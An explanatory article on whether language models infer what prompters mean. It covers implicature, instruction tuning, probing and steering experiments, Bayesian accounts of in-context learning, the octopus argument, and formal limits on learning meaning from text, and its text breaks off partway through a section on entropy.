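# Whether language models infer the intended meaning behind prompts

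## What it means to infer a prompter's meaning

A person pastes an email about a meeting into a chatbot and types "Can you make this shorter?" They want a shorter email, and they probably also want it to keep the meeting time and roughly the same tone, though they typed neither. Read literally, their question is only about whether the chatbot can shorten the email, and "Yes" would be a complete answer. Chatbots now handle requests like this one well, but it is much less clear whether they do it by working out what the person wanted. People who disagree about this are often arguing about different claims.

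A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The prompt is the text a person gives the model to get something done, and the prompter is the person who wrote it. A prompt has a literal meaning, which is what its words mean by the conventions of the language, and an intended meaning, which is what the prompter wanted the reader to understand or do. The question is whether language models estimate the intended meaning and use that estimate. This matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot, and in a particular way to social scientists, who have begun to prompt models to score politicians or sort texts and then treat the answers as data.

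### What a speaker says and what a speaker means

The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study systematically how what speakers mean can differ from what they say. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she is not going, but she doesn't say so. Grice called this kind of meaning implicature. The speaker conveys it without saying it, and the hearer works it out from context.

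Alan's evidence includes her words, his own question, the assumption that she was answering it, and the background knowledge that going to Paul's party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same four words would have conveyed that she was going to work. So nobody could infer the implicature from the sentence alone. The observation is older than Grice's term for it. The chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's point that someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may conclude that the speaker did not see them all, because otherwise the speaker would most likely have said so.

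The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hearers usually work out what a speaker means instantly and without effort. "Inferring" a meaning therefore need not involve deliberate reasoning, in people or in anything else. Grice defined implicature for statements, so "Can you make this shorter?" falls outside his definition. Philosophers treat it as an indirect speech act, a request that someone makes by asking a question. The difference matters little here, because in both cases the hearer has to infer something the words do not state.

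### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, where $x_i$ is the token that followed the earlier ones. A base model has had only this training.

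Nothing in that formula refers to requests. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike said the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." That is a reasonable guess about a web page, since a page with one such line may well go on to related topics, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

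Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3.

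The contractors were instructed to do their best to infer the intent of whoever wrote each prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. So the models learned from other people's guesses about what prompters meant, and the training data left out some of the prompts that most needed interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could differ from what the user intended. The contractors who did the training work agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

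Perhaps not much of the ability to respond to intended meaning comes from this second stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. That does not settle the question, because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. But it does make the base model interesting, because if OpenAI was right, training on text alone had already produced most of what an assistant needs to respond to what people mean.

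### Whether "only continuing text" rules out inference

An instruction-tuned model still emits one token at a time. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts this as an accurate description of the mechanism but not as a complete account of the system. A common argument relies on token-by-token generation alone to conclude that the model is only continuing text and so cannot be working out what anyone means.

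Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue this point with two imagined models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg. Explaining that requires describing what each model has learned about how words and sentences relate to each other. Grzankowski and colleagues add that anyone who wants to reduce the model to its lowest level should not stop at tokens, since underneath there is only arithmetic on arrays of numbers. Hardly anyone wants to go that far, and it is hard to find a principled reason for stopping exactly one level up.

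It seems right that a language model predicts the next token, but that leaves open how it does so. It might do so partly by estimating what the writer wanted, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models sometimes do this. It might also not need to. People have typed "Can you…" followed by a task so often, and others have so often responded by doing the task, that a model could learn to respond the same way without estimating what anyone wanted. It is harder to explain in this way why a model asked to shorten an email keeps the meeting time without being told to. The explanation is still possible, since shortened emails in the training text presumably tend to keep their meeting times too. A model could therefore both predict the next token and infer what the writer meant, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does both.

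### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who reports that "the model got what I meant" may be making any of four claims:

- (a) The output fits what the prompter meant.
- (b) The model's internal state carries information about what the prompter meant.
- (c) That information drives the output.
- (d) The model understands the prompter, or has intentions of its own.

Some of these can hold without the others. A model could shorten an email well by following a learned template, without estimating what the person wants, so (a) would hold without (b). A model could also have information about what the person wants and act on it, but write too poorly to shorten the email well. Then (b) and (c) would hold without (a).

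The evidence for (a) is behavioural and comes from comparing the output with what the prompter wanted. The prompter is the best judge of that, but studies often have to rely on someone else. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a single good answer is weak evidence of anything beyond itself, because familiar wording can produce it. Under the stricter test they propose, a traveller who asks "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" should get the same answers as one who asks "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?", because both want the same thing, and a traveller who wants something else should get different answers.

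The test gave five models 24 numerical estimation tasks, with 12 intents per task and ten paraphrases made by translating prompts through other languages and back into English. The analysis then divided the variation in each model's answers into shares due to intent and wording, with a remainder for randomness and uncertainty. Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and around 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models' answers also shifted more with the wording.

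In the example Kunievsky and Evans give, the change of intent is a different income in a question about tax, with the rest of the sentence held fixed. The income appears in the prompt as a number, so a model that followed only the literal meaning could do very well. A model that misread every version of a question in the same way would also pass the consistency half of the test. The method measures whether answers follow the content of a request when its phrasing changes, which is necessary but far from sufficient for understanding what people mean.

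Claim (b) concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. Researchers usually study these with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or blunt criticism. The two versions differed only in an earlier clause and ended with the same words. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the probe distinguished the two wishes with an accuracy of 1.00 on new phrasings. A classifier given only the words scored 0.48, about chance.

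A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract the information, but the model may not use it, and in this case it often didn't. When the sender wanted only recognition, the same model gave just that in 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest.

Testing (c) requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher adds a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) to the activations as the model generates text, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. When Kwon steered towards recognition, the share of replies that respected the wish rose to 98%. This is decent evidence that something closely tied to the represented wish can control the reply. It doesn't show that this happens without steering, and the 65% suggests that in this model the control is then only weak.

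No experiment of this kind settles (d), because the answer depends on what understanding and intention are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on an occasion. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or sports equipment. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the outputs do have meaning, without attributing any mental life to models. On their view, the social conventions of a language and the mechanics of producing it are enough to make a sentence meaningful.

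Both sides can agree that the shortened email is useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs they regard as meaningless. But they also say that models trained only on text cannot interpret the communicative intentions of others, a view associated with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages. If interpreting requires having attitudes of one's own, this claim is a form of (d). If it only requires carrying information about what the other person meant, the claim is a denial of (b), and probes can provide direct evidence about it. Whether language models infer what a prompter meant, in the sense that experiments can address, depends on (a), (b) and (c).

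### When the answer is a measurement

Researchers who use a model to produce data depend on (a) more than the person with the email does. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined papers in eight flagship social science journals that use language models as measurement instruments, to assign values to cases as a questionnaire or a thermometer does. These measurements are often central to the analysis, but checks on their validity are limited and inconsistent.

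Suppose a political scientist wants to know how populist 500 campaign speeches are. She uses "populism" to mean the idea that politics sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Populism is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, no one can measure directly. She gives a language model each speech with the prompt "How populist is this, from 0 to 10?"

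Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. If a speech scores 8 today, 8 tomorrow and 8 after she rewords the question, the instrument is reliable for that speech. The share of variation that Kunievsky and Evans attribute to wording is a form of unreliability. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores measure the construct she intends. Journalists also call a politician populist for being loud, or for promising tax cuts that voters will like. If the model's scores follow that looser usage, a speech about tax cuts may reliably score 8 even though it isn't populist in the sense she means.

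She can look for the problem by comparing her scores with other measures. They should correlate with other measures of populism (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with measures of something else, such as rudeness (discriminant validity). *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) warns that matching human labels does not establish validity, and that the scores have to track the intended concept rather than the model's prior associations. If her coders also had the journalists' sense of the word in mind, they would agree with the model even though both had missed what she meant.

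Her prompt is literally clear but doesn't specify which sense of "populist" she has in mind, and the scores are useful only if they measure the sense she intended. The person with the email can see a bad result and type the request again, but she can't tell just by looking at a column of 500 numbers whether they measure something else. She can check 50 of the speeches by hand. Whether the other 450 scores fit her meaning equally well depends on what produced the fit in those 50, so (b) and (c) should interest her even if she has no view about (d).

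## Why predicting text may require inferring the writer's intention

Training on text alone may lead a model to carry information about what the prompter meant (claim b) and to use that information in producing its output (claim c). People's beliefs and wants affect the words they choose, so a program that predicts those words should do better if it estimates the beliefs and wants behind them, even though it receives only the words. Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made this argument in 2022 against the common view that models trained only on text can't capture the purposes for which people use language.

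### From beliefs to words

Andreas describes the origin of a body of text in three steps, using a model of action that he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. The writer forms a communicative intention $I$, which is something to get across to readers so that they act in a way that serves those desires. Finally, the writer produces an utterance $U$ to carry out the intention. In symbols,

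$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I),$$

where "$\sim$" means "drawn at random from". A customer who believes that a pair of trousers runs small, and who would like to spare other people the trouble, forms the intention to warn them and writes a one-star review. Only the review reaches the training data.

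Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this, so a model can't predict the rest well by repeating what usually comes next. Andreas points out that a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient is likely to believe.

An ideal predictor would deal with its uncertainty about the intention by averaging:

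$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{I} p(w \mid x, I)\; p(I \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $w$ is a possible next word. The first factor is the probability of that word if the writer has intention $I$. The second is the posterior, the probability of $I$ given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $p(x \mid I)\,p(I)$, the probability that a writer with this intention would produce this text multiplied by how common the intention was to begin with (the prior).

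For example, say a text opens with a question about the French Revolution. It comes either from a school worksheet, whose author wants pupils to work out the answer, or from a question-and-answer page, whose author wants to tell readers the answer. Give each a prior of 0.5. Now the characters "A:" appear. Suppose they follow a question with probability 0.02 on worksheets and 0.60 on question-and-answer pages. The posterior for the page is then

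$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.30}{0.31} \approx 0.97.$$

If an answer follows "A:" 95% of the time on such pages and 10% of the time on worksheets, which mostly leave a blank, the probability that an answer comes next is now about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to give a base model a prompt in the form "Q: … A:". The format greatly changes the estimate of who is writing and why, even though the question is the same.

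Andreas makes two claims about real models. C1 says that when models predict the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, or of people mentioned in it. C2 says that these representations then drive the prediction, in the same way that a person's intentions drive what the person says. C1 is a version of (b) and C2 a version of (c), except that they cover the writer of any text, not just someone with a request.

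Neither claim implies that the model as a whole believes or intends anything. A model trained on the writing of people who disagree has no single set of beliefs, and at the start of a new text it isn't committed to any. Each word it generates narrows the range of writers who could have produced the text so far, and later words have to fit that narrower range.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

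To show that a network could learn to do this without any labels, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, unlabelled by author type, and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text piece by piece and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read.

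Inferring the author's type makes the next proposition easier to predict. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, the next proposition in the encyclopedia as a whole is as likely to come from one set as from the other. But after five propositions from set A, the author must be either an A-type or an O-type who picked from set A five times by chance. An O-type has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. If A-types and O-types are equally common, the posterior probability of an A-type is therefore 32/33, and the next proposition will come from set A with a probability of about 0.985.

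When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token predicted the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. If each proposition is one token, 98% is about the highest accuracy possible under the assumptions above, because roughly 2% of all articles are O-type but look like A or B up to that point. This is his evidence for C1. To test C2, he set the network's initial hidden state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type.

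This shows that prediction alone can produce both, at least when the hidden cause has three possible values and is the only thing connecting one proposition to the next. Real writers differ in far more ways. Andreas also notes that some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and that automated processes produce some of the rest.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The value of one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.9%. When they held the unit at a positive or negative value, the LSTM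 generated reviews with the matching sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes included praise.

Andreas treats the unit as representing one part of a reviewer's intention, which is to convey a good or bad opinion of the product. That seems fair, but reviews are an easy case because reviewers tend to state their opinion. Radford and colleagues list an earlier classifier that relied on short word sequences and labelled reviews, and it reached 91.9% on the same test. The unit could be tracking either what the writer wanted to convey or the tone of the words so far. These agree in most reviews, so distinguishing them would require cases where they differ, such as sarcasm.

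For desires, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, a GPT-3-era model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. We would expect these results if a prompt changes how likely the model is to imitate each kind of writer, though 42% of the answers given with the professor prompt were still untruthful.

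### Inferring a task from examples

A base model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains it in much the same way as Andreas explains the inference of intentions. The paper gives the example of a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. The prompt never states the task, so this is a case of task inference.

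Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden concept governs each training document. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such documents better if it infers the concept from the first few sentences, and it can then infer a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way. Its prediction is again a weighted average, but over concepts instead of intentions.

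More examples shift the weights quickly. If each example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, three examples reduce the rival's relative weight to a thousandth of what it was. The complication is that a list of examples is an odd text. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept and can mislead the comparison. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that the right concept $\theta^*$ is distinguishable from every rival $\theta$:

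$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Each term on the left measures how differently the two concepts predict the $j$th token of an example that is $k$ tokens long. The terms on the right account for errors from unnatural beginnings and joins. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

They also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when they trained on a single concept or on documents with random transitions between tokens, so it depended on having different hidden concepts to tell apart during training. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts that were absent from training. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%,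 which fits poorly with the idea that the networks simply infer what the examples have in common.

The proof concerns an ideal predictor of one kind of artificial text, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that it does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large language models, again treating output as inference over latent concepts. But a concept here is a pattern that a document follows, and two people with different purposes could follow the same pattern.

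### When the intention is nearly certain

Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, makes the intention itself the hidden variable. A writer picks an intention $\theta$ and then a message $x$ that expresses it. The ambiguity of the message, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the most probability that an ideal reader would leave for all other intentions taken together. It is zero for a computer program, on Jiang's account, and small but rarely zero for a meaningful sentence. The central result is a bound on how far the model's replies can stray:

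$$\bigl|\,p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x, \theta_x)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to a reply $y$, and $q(y \mid x, \theta_x)$ is the probability $y$ would have if the true intention $\theta_x$ were known. The bound follows from the averaging formula because, if the true intention has at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the weight, the others can move the average by at most $\varepsilon$.

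Further messages with the same intention reduce the ambiguity, which is why examples in a prompt help. Jiang multiplies the ambiguities of independent messages, so two messages at 0.2 each have a combined ambiguity of 0.04. This is slightly too low, since Bayes' rule gives 1/17 (about 0.06) if there are two intentions that were equally likely beforehand, but the ambiguity still falls quickly.

Jiang assumes that the model has matched the true distribution of text, which would take unlimited data and a large enough network, and accepts that the theory doesn't apply to small models. A bigger problem for unclear prompts is that a bound of $\varepsilon$ is only useful when $\varepsilon$ is small. When the political scientist asks how populist a speech is, she has one sense of the word in mind. If people who write such questions mean her sense six times in ten, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, and even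 a perfect model of text, which estimates the range of intentions correctly, would give answers that suit some other sense about four times in ten.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use a similar sum to explain the probability of whole sentences:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the message the writer wants to express, and $g$ is whether the writer expresses it grammatically. GPT-2, an early base model, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the faulty "The moon emerge". On this account, that is because people on Earth rarely have anything to say about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 pairs of correct and faulty sentences in English and Chinese, and the results largely agreed with it. When the two sentences in a pair meant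 nearly the same thing, their probabilities tended to be high or low together. This correlation generally weakened as the meanings became less similar.

This is good evidence that a model's probabilities reflect what people are likely to want to say. It is weaker evidence that a model can work out what someone meant by a given sentence, because Hu and colleagues assume for simplicity that each grammatical sentence expresses exactly one message. This assumption excludes replies such as Barb's "I have to work", which conveys different things in answer to different questions.

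### From the writer of a text to the person asking

If a base model estimates the intention of whoever wrote the text so far, it can use that estimate to continue as the same writer. But a person who types a question into a chatbot wants a reply from someone else that serves their purpose. Ouyang and colleagues gave this mismatch as a reason for instruction tuning. They also wanted models to act on implicit intentions, such as the wish for a model to stay truthful and avoid bias and harm. Nearly any user can be assumed to want those things. The wish to keep the meeting time in a shortened email is more specific, so a model has to infer it from the request and the email.

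Predicting text partly overlaps with inferring what a writer wants, because a lot of training text consists of people replying to each other. To predict a good reply on a help forum, it helps to estimate what the person asking wanted, since the person replying was trying to do the same. But forums also contain jokes, complaints about the question and posts from people with the same problem, and a base model has to assign each of these a probability that matches how often it occurs in that context.

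Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, explain the difference with a biased coin. If it lands heads 70% of the time, and people report the results faithfully, a good model of their reports should produce "heads" 70% of the time. Someone who has to guess the next toss should say heads every time. Base models learn to match the distribution of text, whereas users usually want the best response. Wagner and Abend write the probability of a way of responding, $f$, given a prompt $x$, as

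$$p(f \mid x) \propto p(f)\; p(x \mid f).$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes $p(f)$, making some ways of responding more probable whatever the prompt. Training on written demonstrations changes $p(f \mid x)$ directly. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights. They raise $p(x \mid f)$, because a prompt with worked answers is more likely to occur where somebody responds the way those answers do.

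Jiang gets to a similar place by giving the reply an intention of its own. For unambiguous language,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta \mid \theta_x)\; q(y \mid \theta),$$

where $\theta_x$ is the intention behind the prompt and $\theta$ is the intention behind the reply. After a question, a base model might put some weight on answering it, some on mocking it and some on asking another. Ideally, tuning would change only these transition weights, $q(\theta \mid \theta_x)$, and leave the wording of replies as it was. A change in the response to one intention would then carry over to every prompt with that intention, which would explain why a small amount of tuning can have such a large effect. Jiang acknowledges that nobody knows how to restrict tuning in this way, because the intentions are hidden.

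On this view, instruction tuning mainly teaches the model how to act on its interpretation of a prompt. That would fit OpenAI's suggestion that tuning unlocks existing abilities, and Kwon's finding that a model's activations can encode what a sender wants, though its replies often don't reflect it. But this view is a theory about an ideal model, and tuning on thousands of demonstrations could also change how a model interprets requests.

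### Predicting well without the hidden cause

The averaging formula does not by itself show that a model infers the writer's intention. It is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any correct set of predictions, however the model arrives at them. In the worksheet example, a model could learn that an answer follows a question and "A:" 92% of the time without estimating anyone's purpose, and it would make the same prediction as a model that weighed two kinds of author.

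*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives a related example of a scene in a bar, where the word "bar" can affect which words are likely much later in the text. A statistician can model this with either a hidden context shared by the whole document or long-range dependence between words. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that the best possible prediction requires only a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the text so far that keeps whatever matters for the next token. In Andreas's encyclopedia, that summary amounts to the probability of each type of author, so a perfect predictor must have those probabilities in some form. In ordinary text, the summary can omit differences between intentions that don't affect the words that follow.

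It is hard to check whether a model of text has inferred what writers intended, because nobody has a record of their intentions. Planetary orbits are easier to test because their hidden cause, gravity, is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of gravitational forces to see whether it would predict the rest according to Newton's law. Its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead, and that law changed depending on which slice of data was used. Models trained on the board game Othello relied more on the set of legal next moves than on the full board position, and that set is enough to predict a legal move.

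Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the design of the model. It had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, and at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. With continuous coordinates, and noise added during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as in Newton's account. So learning to predict can lead a model to the deeper cause, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it. The ellipse, also a hidden cause of a sort, was enough for the task. A language model might similarly infer only the type of document and predict well without estimating what the author intended.

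Inferring the right variable may not help much either if the model uses it poorly. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, compared ordinary transformers with versions that had to compress the examples through a bottleneck before applying them to a new case. The bottleneck was meant to prevent shortcuts, such as comparing the new case directly with each example. Both kinds did well on data like their training data, and the bottleneck brought no general advantage on other data. The bottleneck often contained the right hidden variable, but the part of the network that made the predictions used it badly. When the researchers supplied the correct prediction rule for some of the tasks, performance on unfamiliar data improved significantly. In Andreas's argument, evidence for C1 is therefore only weak evidence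 for C2.

Models may also have particular trouble with prompts. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) finds that uncertainty about the task limits how well a model can do with a prompt, whatever its earlier training. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) measured how far transformers fall short of the best performance possible under that uncertainty. They generated sequences from a family of about 12,000 hidden processes and calculated the ideal average exactly. The transformers matched it on the first few tokens, departed from it while many processes were still plausible, and moved back towards it as the sequence grew longer. The gap was smaller in larger models but appeared at all four sizes.

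Gagnon and colleagues suspect the cause is that models have a fixed amount of computation per token, and weighing many possibilities takes more computation than applying one. They studied small models trained on artificial sequences, so the result may not carry over to current chatbots. If it does, it matters more for requests than for most other text, because a request like "Can you make this shorter?" is brief and could mean several things. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that models with further reinforcement learning may already partly avoid the problem by asking for clarification or looking things up.

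## What text alone leaves open about a speaker's meaning

Even a model that weighed every possible intention perfectly would have to guess when a text fits more than one. How often it guessed wrong would depend on how much of the speaker's meaning is in the words rather than the situation. Some researchers argue that a system with access only to words can't learn what they mean at all, while others have tried to calculate how much of the meaning it would miss.

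### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

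The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to praise A's projects, so the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help her.

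The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open.
3. A language model trains on form alone, which is the observable side of language (marks, bytes or sounds).
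4. Form alone contains too little information to learn which expressions go with which intents.

If all four are true, a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller apply this to the conventional meanings of words as well as to what speakers intend. So when Barb says "I have to work", the octopus would miss her hint and also wouldn't know what "work" means.

Most of the disagreement is about whether form contains too little information to infer a speaker's meaning. Andreas argues that intentions shape text and so leave traces in it, which is a reason to doubt that it does. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter. They say people keep forming new intents, so a learner that doesn't grasp meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that a learner must either grasp meaning or memorise, and models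 also generalise to messages that nobody has sent before.

When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice in reply to such messages, so the story was a poor guide to how models would behave. But chatbots have had more than form to learn from, so their success doesn't refute the argument. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn some meaning from data that represent people's intents, and the contractors' rankings used in instruction tuning are plausibly data of this kind. The argument applies most directly to base models. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

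### What a learner could get from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on Java code that then has to run a program. One objection is that real code contains tests, which give hints about what the code means. For example, a programmer who sets x to 3 may add a line asserting that x equals 3, and programmers mostly write assertions that are true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could infer from such hints.

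One thought experiment gives a learner much more information than any text contains. The learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets the right answer. From a finite number of these questions, it has to build representations of the expressions that let it tell whether any two are equal in any given context.

The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then uses that string's position as the representation. Expressions with equal values therefore get the same number.

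Learning can become impossible when values depend on context. Suppose that a language has a secret number $m$, which may be infinite, and that its programs check whether some number $n$ is less than $m$. The learner has to find out whether the check is true for every $n$, which happens only if $m$ is infinite. A learner that has tried every $n$ up to 1,000 would get the same answers whether $m$ was 1,001 or infinite. However many values it tries, some finite $m$ would give the same answers as an infinite one, so no algorithm can be right about every language in this family.

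The proof shows that the learner fails a severe standard, which allows no mistakes in any of infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if $n$ has a known maximum, the learner can find $m$ by repeatedly halving the range. With a maximum of one million, this takes about 20 questions. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The values in their proof most naturally represent conventional meanings, but the result would still hold if they represented speakers' intentions and the learner could ask about those. Someone who wants a shorter email doesn't need a reader who is never wrong, so it would be more useful to know how often a reader can be right from the text alone.

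### Counting what the words leave open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, give an upper limit on this. In their model of communication, $M$ is the speaker's intended meaning and $U$ is the utterance. The context $C$ is everything else the speaker and listener share, including who they are, what they can see and what they said earlier. Context affects what the speaker wants to say and how much of it they put into words.

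They measure uncertainty as entropy, written $H$, in bits. Four equally likely meanings amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, two equally likely meanings to 1 bit, and a certain meaning to none. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Here $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for a listener who knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this is generally small, because people usually understand each other. The term $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the uncertainty left by the utterance that the context removes.

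Suppose "this" in "Can you make this shorter?" is equally likely to mean an email, its last paragraph, its subject line or its list of recipients. Anyone who could see the sender's screen would know which one the sender meant, but the text alone leaves 2 bits of uncertainty.

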